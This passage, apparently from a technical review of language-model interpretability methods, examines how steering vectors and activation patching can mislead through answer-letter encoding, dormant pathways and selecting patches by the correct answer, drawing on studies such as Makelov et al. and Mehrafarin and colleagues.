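| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
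| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The two explanations predict the same shift under the original assignment, so the shift of 4.63 isn't evidence for one over the other. Under all five new assignments, the vector's effect matched the original letters more than the meaning, and in two of them the vector moved the model away from the intended meaning.

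When Gao and colleagues reordered the options and replaced A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3, the vector still tended to steer the model towards the corresponding symbol, such as Z or 3 in place of C, over the option now in the original row. The effect was therefore not simply a preference for a position on the page. But it was much weaker with new symbols, falling in Mistral from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3. Qwen was an exception in this larger test, as the effect there depended more on the options' meaning than on their symbols (2.20 against 1.55).

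To find which part of the vector was responsible, they calculated which directions of change in the internal state most affected the models' preferences between letters. They kept between 4 and 16 of these directions per model and split each vector into the part along them and the remainder. The first part contained 15.4% of the vector's squared length, or about 39% of its length, but retained 96.3% of the letter effect. The remainder, with 84.6% of the squared length, retained 1.0% of the effect. Removing the letter-related part did not make the vector's effect depend more closely on the meaning.

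The letters seem to have entered the vector through the prompts. When Gao and colleagues built the vector from states at the end of the scenario, before the question and options, the letter effect fell by 98.3%. Among vectors scaled to equal lengths, those at half depth followed the meaning slightly more than the letters, while those at three quarters depth clearly followed the letters.

They also tested whether steering improved the models' judgement, which is closer to the question of retrieval. In pairs such as the chef and the engineer, a helpful vector should make the model better at telling which of the two deserves the higher label. The vector pushed models towards an answer but did not make them better at working out when it was right. Compared with random vectors, steering lowered their accuracy at ranking these pairs by 0.17 to 1.48 percentage points, depending on the answer format.

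### Where other datasets differed

On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the average again favoured the original letters under all five new assignments, although Qwen followed the meaning in all five. On Social Chemistry 101, where models label actions as bad, ok or good, the average favoured the meaning every time.

The difference may come from the depth at which the vectors were added rather than from the questions. For Social Chemistry 101, Gao and colleagues added them about halfway through Llama, Mistral and Gemma, instead of three quarters of the way. At the halfway point, the NormBank vectors also favoured the meaning. But the two experiments also differed in steering strength and prompt format, so the cause remains open.

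The problem also occurs with interventions outside the residual stream. Averaged across three models, a version of Inference-Time Intervention followed the letters on NormBank under all five new assignments. Gao and colleagues excluded a fourth model, Llama, because the method had not improved its score under the original assignment.

None of these datasets tests factual recall, but factual questions with lettered options have the same structure. If a researcher builds a steering vector from a question where "Canberra" is option B, the vector may encode only the letter "B" and nothing about Australia.

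### What this means for truthfulness scores

Researchers often measure truthfulness with TruthfulQA. *DISCO* (2025) uses a newer format of the test, recommended by the dataset's creators, that pairs the best correct answer with the best incorrect one. It splits the questions into separate sets for building, tuning and testing the vectors. This prevents a vector from scoring well by storing the test answers, but if the options have letters, the vector can still encode information about the letters.

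*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* asks models to choose between A and B on TruthfulQA and builds its vectors from the questions they get right and the ones they get wrong. Shuffling the options doesn't fully protect this design. For example, a hypothetical model that prefers A might answer 200 questions, half with the correct answer at A and half at B.

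| | Truth at A | Truth at B | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | Answers A 90 times, B 10 times | Answers A 50 times, B 50 times | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| After lowering A's logit by 1.1 | Answers A 75 times, B 25 times | Answers A 25 times, B 75 times | 150 of 200 (75%) |

Before steering, the model chose A in 90 of its 140 right answers (64%) and in 50 of its 60 wrong ones (83%). Subtracting the average state for wrong answers from the average for right ones could therefore give a vector that points partly from A to B. Adding it would reduce the preference for A and raise accuracy by five points, even if the model learned nothing new about any question. (The second row assumes that questions within each group are equally difficult.)

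A researcher can check whether the vector favours particular answer letters by swapping the letters while keeping the vector fixed. Scoring the full text of the answers avoids the letters, but the vector could still favour another feature that the correct answers share. For instance, true answers about misconceptions might often be denials.

Letting the model answer freely is a more direct test than multiple choice, and it can give the opposite result. Gao and colleagues applied published vectors for three behaviours to two Llama 2 chat models. The hallucination vector increased hallucination in both formats. The refusal vector greatly changed multiple-choice scores but changed written answers by only −0.13 on a ten-point scale, with an interval that included zero. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48 but increased sycophancy in written answers by 1.11 points. The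 two formats are scored in different units, so only the directions of the effects are comparable.

For a factual error, even a higher score in both formats wouldn't show how the vector produced the answer. The vector could activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

### Learned directions and dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, explains how this can happen when a researcher patches only one direction of an internal state. If a is the donor state, b is the state it would replace, and v is a vector of length 1, then:

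patched state = b + ((a − b) · v)v

The patch copies the donor's value along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Researchers often use gradient descent to find a v for which the patch makes the model give the donor's answer.

The paper illustrates the problem with a tiny network that outputs its input. An input x produces the hidden state (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. Only the third number carries x to the output. The first also varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

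Suppose the donor input is 5 and the receiving input is 1. Copying the third number from the donor gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Now suppose we patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which excludes the third number. The difference between the two states is (4, 0, 4), and its part along v is (2, 2, 0). The patched state is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used a difference in the first number, which is disconnected, to activate the second, which was dormant.

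Real MLPs have many disconnected directions, which are directions in the hidden state that don't affect what the MLP adds to the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state are disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in factual recall. Their one-direction patches in GPT-2 XL's MLPs often transferred an answer from one fact to another. But the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and copying the MLP's entire hidden state had almost no effect. If the MLP normally supplied the city, copying the whole state should have worked at least as well.

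They also connected this to ROME, which edits one fact in an MLP's weights. From layer 20 to layer 35 of GPT-2 XL, interventions along a single direction could closely approximate ROME's edits. Without the disconnected part, these interventions achieved less than 0.1% of the largest possible rise in the new answer's probability. An edit could therefore work through a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, which would help explain why Hase and colleagues found so little connection between tracing and editing.

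### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". A direction that describes a network's internal states well will often have a disconnected part, because those states naturally vary in ways that the next layer ignores. They argue that this part reflects how the network represents information and is no reason to dismiss the direction.

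Wu and colleagues argue that the test would reject even the third number in the tiny network, which everyone accepts as the real signal. Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8. But the patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and the remainder's length is about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the shortfall worse. Rescaling does the same for the suspicious direction, so this network can't show whether the test distinguishes good directions from bad ones.

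Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the factual experiment. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction supports only a trivial explanation, in which the patch returns the donor's answer. Many directions could do that, and they would probably fail on other facts. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting a direction on many examples and testing it on separate ones, as in the held-out test.

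The two sides therefore agree that a direction fitted to one fact can change the model's answer without showing how the model recalls that fact, which is the most important point for diagnosing an error. They disagree about whether the changed answer still reveals something real about the network.

### What held-out success leaves open

Testing on new examples would not have exposed every dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues also studied sentences that name two people and then say that one gives something to the other. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, GPT-2 Small should name "Mary" as the recipient. The researchers looked for a direction that represents which name came first, and tested it on sentences with new names, objects and wording.

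| Patch | Direction in the MLP | Direction in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Entire state at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The percentages show how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, and values above 100% mean that the model preferred the wrong name on average. The MLP direction still had a substantial effect on new sentences, but most of that effect depended on the disconnected part. The residual stream direction did not have this problem. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because information from earlier layers can't bypass it.

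Wu and colleagues, by contrast, regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything, because the patch changed the model's actual choice in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that the choice usually depends on several components, so one of them can matter without changing the choice alone.

The dispute has since narrowed. The published 2024 version of Makelov and colleagues' paper lists Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as a co-author. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* points out that earlier researchers defined dormant directions as directions that don't vary across inputs. By that definition, any change along them takes the model outside its natural states.

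*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) adds that checking the size of such a change won't reveal the problem, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two natural states. The paper acknowledges Wu and colleagues' view that these effects can be meaningful, but treats them as effects that the network does not produce itself. Copying the whole state leaves the dormant part unchanged, so it is a useful comparison for any learned direction. If patching along the direction restores an answer but copying the whole state from the same place does not, the model was probably not using that place to recall the fact.

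## When the correct answer is used to choose the patch

A researcher who tries many patches on a question and keeps the ones that produce the correct answer has introduced that answer through the choice of patch, even if no donor state or steering vector contains it.

Suppose there are 500 donor states, each of which makes a model write a different number from 1 to 500, whatever the question. For any arithmetic question with an answer in that range, one of the patches will produce the right number. The researcher supplies the answer by checking the 500 outputs against it, and the model calculates nothing. Choosing one patch out of 500 can convey up to log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits, which is enough to specify any of the numbers.

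### How luck accumulates

If each patch succeeds by luck with probability p, and n patches are independent, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 500, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993. A researcher could therefore report that patching recovers 99.3% of questions even though 99 out of 100 patches fail.

| Success rate of one patch | 10 tries | 100 tries | 500 tries |
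|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Real patches are not independent, because neighbouring layers or tokens have similar states and patches from them tend to succeed or fail together. If the 500 patches formed 50 groups of ten, with the same result within each group, there would be only 50 independent tries, and the 99.3% would fall to 39.5%. Questions also differ in how often a patch succeeds by luck. If the rate is 2% on half the questions and zero on the other half, the average is still 1%, but no number of tries will recover more than half the questions.

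The success rate of single patches can't show how much of an "at least one patch works" rate is due to luck. To measure that, a researcher has to repeat the whole search with donors that contain nothing relevant.

### At least one state in the reasoning

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (April 2026) reports the highest recovery figure of this kind. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas gave two models the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. They took each token in the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and copied its state, one layer at a time, into the last position of a prompt that asked for only the answer. After each copy, they let the model write up to 400 tokens.

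| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Chain of thought | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| At least one patch gives the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Llama's chains of thought average about 172 tokens, and the researchers patched about half of its 32 layers, so they had roughly 2,750 chances per question to get the right answer. A single patch gave the right answer about 26% of the time on average, ranging from 33.6% for states in the first quarter of the reasoning to 22.0% for the last quarter. At that average rate, 18 independent tries would give at least one right answer on 99.6% of questions. The 99.5% therefore adds little to the 26%, which is still three times the accuracy without a patch.

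What Llama wrote after the patch is better evidence about how the patches worked.

| Output after the patch | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning in steps | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| One short step | 36.6% |
| Only an answer | 10.8% |

When the patched model gave only an answer, it was right hardly more often than with no patch, which suggests that the donor states didn't usually contain the finished answer. It did much better when it ignored the instruction and wrote out steps. Since Llama solves most of these questions when asked to reason, many patches may have worked just by making it reason again. Patching in states from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with only 13.2% for states from the numbers going into a calculation, which also fits this explanation.

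Some patches may still have inserted an answer. Answer-only outputs were right 15.3% of the time when the state came from the last quarter of the reasoning, versus 9.1% for the first quarter. In Llama, states at one group of number tokens did unusually well (32.3%). Mehrafarin and colleagues attribute this to the final answer often being among those tokens.

They also tested whether any disturbance would produce the right answer. They took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions and replaced each donor state with a random vector of the same length. Of these, 20.7% still gave the right answer, so they concluded that generic disturbance accounts for roughly a fifth of the effect.

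This control has its own selection problem. The original patches score 100% because the researchers kept only the successes, while the random vectors get one fresh try each. If the original states had been pure noise, with each try succeeding 20.7% of the time, the control would have produced the same result. The fair comparison is with the 26% success rate of all the original patches, so the states' content can have added at most 26 percentage points. It probably added more than 5, because successful patches come disproportionately from easy questions, where noise also does better. The researchers left out the unsuccessful patches because noise could turn some of them into successes by chance, but judging the 99.5% requires knowing how many.

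### Sorting states by the correct answer

In November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas went a step further in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They covered 25 tasks, including GSM8K, logic puzzles and questions about films. For each question, they patched in every state from the chain of thought at a late layer and compared the output with the correct answer from the dataset. They averaged the states that had produced it (c⁺) and the ones that had not (c⁻), and combined the two averages:

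d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

They then turned the last state of the answer-only prompt to point along d, keeping its length, and let the model answer the same question.

| Last state points towards | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Its original direction | 46% | 52% |
| The question's own d | 85% | 86% |
| The question's average failed state, c⁻ | 9% | 16% |
| The average d for the task | 46% | 50% |

Full chains of thought scored 69% and 77% and used about ten times as many tokens. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that for most questions some direction leads the model to the correct answer, and that writing out a long chain is not the shortest way to get there.

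The correct answer to each question was used to build the direction for that question, so the 85% doesn't measure what the model can work out by itself. Suppose that in a yes-or-no task, half the states in a chain make the model say "True" and half make it say "False", regardless of the question. If the correct answer is "True", c⁺ is the average of the states that produce "True", and d will produce it too. If the correct answer is "False", the same states give the opposite direction, which produces "False". The model would therefore score 100% without evaluating any of the questions.

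Llama's results on logical expressions that are either true or false look much like this. About 47% of the states produced the correct answer when patched, and the directions built from them raised accuracy from 58% to 100%, with an average output of three tokens. Pointing the state towards c⁻ instead gave 7%, far below guessing, so the sorting seems able to steer the model towards either answer. (Some of those outputs may have contained no readable answer, which also counts as wrong.)

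The arithmetic results give the researchers' interpretation more support because the model evidently did some of the calculation after the intervention. With steering, Llama's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 9% to 86%, and it wrote an average of 39 tokens. When asked how much money Ali has after starting with $21 and receiving half of Leila's $100, the unsteered model answered 121. The steered model added $21 and $50 to get $71. In another example, it listed nine musical instruments and counted them correctly, though it had counted six when using chain of thought.

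Even so, worked steps do not remove the effect of selection. If different states lead the model to try different calculations, sorting by the correct answer picks out the states whose calculation happens to reach it. The direction might then contain a solution plan that was selected using the correct answer.

The task averages help separate these effects, because a direction averaged over many questions can't contain each one's answer. On GSM8K, the average direction raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 32%, and on a set of multi-step calculations from 0% to 48%. Part of the gain in arithmetic therefore comes from something the questions share, perhaps a tendency to write out steps. On the logical expressions, accuracy with the average direction was 54%, slightly lower than with no intervention.

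That loss is consistent with answer insertion, since directions towards "True" and "False" would largely cancel, but plans specific to each question would also cancel. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a predictor to produce each question's direction from the answer-only prompt, without the correct answer, but accuracy stayed at the level of the unsteered model. A better predictor might succeed, but so far the gain over all 25 tasks has depended on knowing the answers.

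A more decisive test would be to apply the direction from the question about Ali to a version in which Leila has $60. An output of 51 would mean that the direction had prompted a calculation, while 71 would suggest that it contained the original answer.

### Back-patching

Back-patching copies a later state of the failing run into an earlier layer, so it doesn't need a state from another run. Biran and colleagues used it on two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and counted a failure as fixed if any combination of source and target layer produced the right answer.

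A model with L layers has L(L − 1)/2 such combinations, which gives the pair counts in the table. The last two columns show the share of failures fixed by patching at the end of the first step ("Imagine") or at the end of the prompt.

| Model | Layer pairs | Failures | First step | End of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 496 | 351 | 41.0% | 42.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 780 | 413 | 32.4% | 36.1% |
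| Llama 3 8B | 496 | 371 | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3,160 | 595 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 202 | 66.3% | 56.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 372 | 63.2% | 61.8% |

For the three models with 496 pairs, a success rate of 0.1% to 0.2% per pair would produce these figures if the pairs were independent. We can't rule out that luck produced them, because there was no comparison with random states. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, because only some of the patches work.

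They also report that the models kept 100% of their originally correct answers. The same rule applies here, so an answer counts as kept if even one pair leaves it intact. This does not show that a patch that fixes failures would be harmless on other questions.

Other results give some support to their explanation that the model identifies John Lennon too late to look up his spouse. In Llama 3 8B, the answer to the first step became readable at layer 11.9 on average in failing runs and 8.9 in successful ones. Three of the other models showed a smaller delay, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the answer became readable slightly earlier in failing runs.

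Using the model's own state does not fully rule out answer insertion either. In 33% to 65% of the failures, the researchers could decode the final answer from a state at the end of the prompt. Copying such a state to an earlier layer may have given the model another chance to use an answer it had already computed.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) suggests instead that the early layers recall the relevant facts too weakly, and that inserting states from deeper layers there makes the model more likely to recall them. On this explanation, the success of back-patching would not depend on the order in which the model takes the two steps.

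Two 2025 studies don't choose the best pair of layers for each question. *Auto-Patching* keeps the source and target five layers apart and finds that accuracy peaks when the source is around layers 10 to 12. *Back Attention* builds a route from higher to lower layers into the model itself. On an arithmetic dataset, a one-layer transformer with this route performed about as well as an ordinary two-layer one.

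### Back-patching images

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used back-patching to test why three vision-language models did worse on images than on equivalent text. They found that the states of image tokens become similar to those of matching text only in later layers, so they copied these later states into earlier layers. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points across five tasks and closed about 32% of the gap.

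They chose one setting for each model and task, so they could not have used the correct answers to pick a different patch for each question. But they searched hundreds of combinations of layers and don't describe using separate questions to choose among them. Suppose a useless setting changes a tenth of the answers, with an equal chance of fixing or breaking each. On their smallest image task, which has 245 questions, it would typically raise or lower accuracy by about 2 points. The best of several hundred independent settings like this would appear to gain about 6 points by chance. With 1,265 questions, it would appear to gain a little under 3.

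The three models gained 0.3, 2.4 and 1.8 points on factual questions about pictured people and landmarks, with 1,265 questions per model. Selection could plausibly account for gains of this size, but hardly for all the others, such as one model's 17.8-point gain at judging the mood of a scene. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard test of answering questions about images, the models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points, also more than this calculation would predict.

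Nikankin and colleagues ran a control that does not depend on the best setting. They also back-patched the text versions and compared their gains with those of the images for every pair of layers. The images gained more in about 79% of cases, which suggests that extra processing alone was not responsible. Factual recall was again the exception, with the text versions gaining more for over half the pairs in two of the three models.

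*Process then Retrieve* (2026) concludes that image states are already usable early on, which complicates the idea that image information arrives too late. In PaliGemma2-10B, copying these states forwards, from early or middle layers into later ones, also seemed to help, raising the average logit from 12.85 to 16.44. However, the loss fell only from 12.26 to 10.03. If this is the usual negative log-probability of the right answer, that answer still typically had a probability of less than one in ten thousand.

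### Choosing the patch on other questions

A researcher can prevent this kind of selection by splitting the questions into two sets. They use the first set to try different layers, positions, donors and strengths. They then settle on one patch, or on a rule that chooses a patch without using the correct answer, and apply it once to each question in the second set. Tai's advice to choose a layer before comparing donors follows similar reasoning.

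Luck can inflate the result much less when one patch is chosen for all questions than when one is chosen for each question. Mehrafarin and colleagues report that when Llama could write a long enough output, the best single combination of layer and relative position recovered 80% of the GSM8K questions. They selected this combination on the same 1,319 questions, but the random error in the percentage is only about 1 point, so even the best of several thousand combinations would probably score no more than 5 points above its true rate. The 80% is therefore much more meaningful than the 99.5%, although the combination would still need testing on new questions.

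It is easy to miss when a test only partly separates choosing the patch from evaluating it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a test that picks candidate layers using other cases but still takes the best layer and position within each case. A second test in the paper avoids this problem by choosing the exact layer and position on other cases.

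Steering studies face the same choice. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a simple rule to fix the layer in advance, just past the middle of the model. It chooses the strength and type of intervention once, on separate validation questions for one small model, and reuses them everywhere. *Where to Steer* (2026) builds a separate vector for each input from one response that shows the target behaviour and one that does not. But it calls these "oracle" vectors, and uses them to choose layers and to train a network that predicts steering vectors.

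It is harder to choose a patch for each question without using the correct answer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) chooses the steering layer by measuring how well a direction separates two groups of training examples. This method also worked for open-ended answers. On some multiple-choice datasets, the model's internal state also predicted whether steering had succeeded on a particular question, but it did not when the model wrote freely.

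*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) is the most complete example of choosing a patch in advance. It studied Ouro, a family of models that pass each token through the same layers four times, with each pass called a loop. The questions required two steps, such as "What color is in Bob's box?", where one line of the prompt says which box is Bob's and another says which colour is in it. Mu and Wang copied the queries, the vectors that help determine which tokens the model attends to, from the third loop into the first loop at the end of the prompt.

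The researchers chose the loops, position and layers to patch before the first run. On questions that the model got wrong after the first loop and right after the third, patching in queries from the same question restored the right answer 89.8% of the time for the smaller model and 96.9% for the larger one. Queries from other questions restored it 23.7% and 20.6% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among four colours. The researchers used the correct answers to select the questions, but they compared both kinds of query on the same questions.

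A fixed patch can still insert the answer, because the third loop had already reached the right answer. Mu and Wang therefore took queries from a donor prompt in which Bob had a different box. The model most often gave the colour that its own prompt listed for the donor's box (45.0% and 48.0%), and less often the donor's answer (13.3% and 8.2%). The queries seem to have carried more information about where to look than about the colour itself.

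The effect was much weaker on ordinary two-step questions with passages of text. The smaller model showed no clear benefit. In the larger one, the patch restored 33.6% of answers, compared with 19.4% for queries from other questions. On a new set of questions, the figures were 31.8% and 23.6%. Patching only the last quarter of the layers worked better, restoring 62.7% against 32.8%. That analysis was unplanned, so it was repeated on the new questions, where the patch restored 63.6% against 38.2%. But in a test of whether the queries redirected the model to the donor's intermediate answer, the result was 27.7%, against 26.2% for unrelated queries. The patch helps on new questions, but it is unclear whether the model retrieves those answers in the same way.
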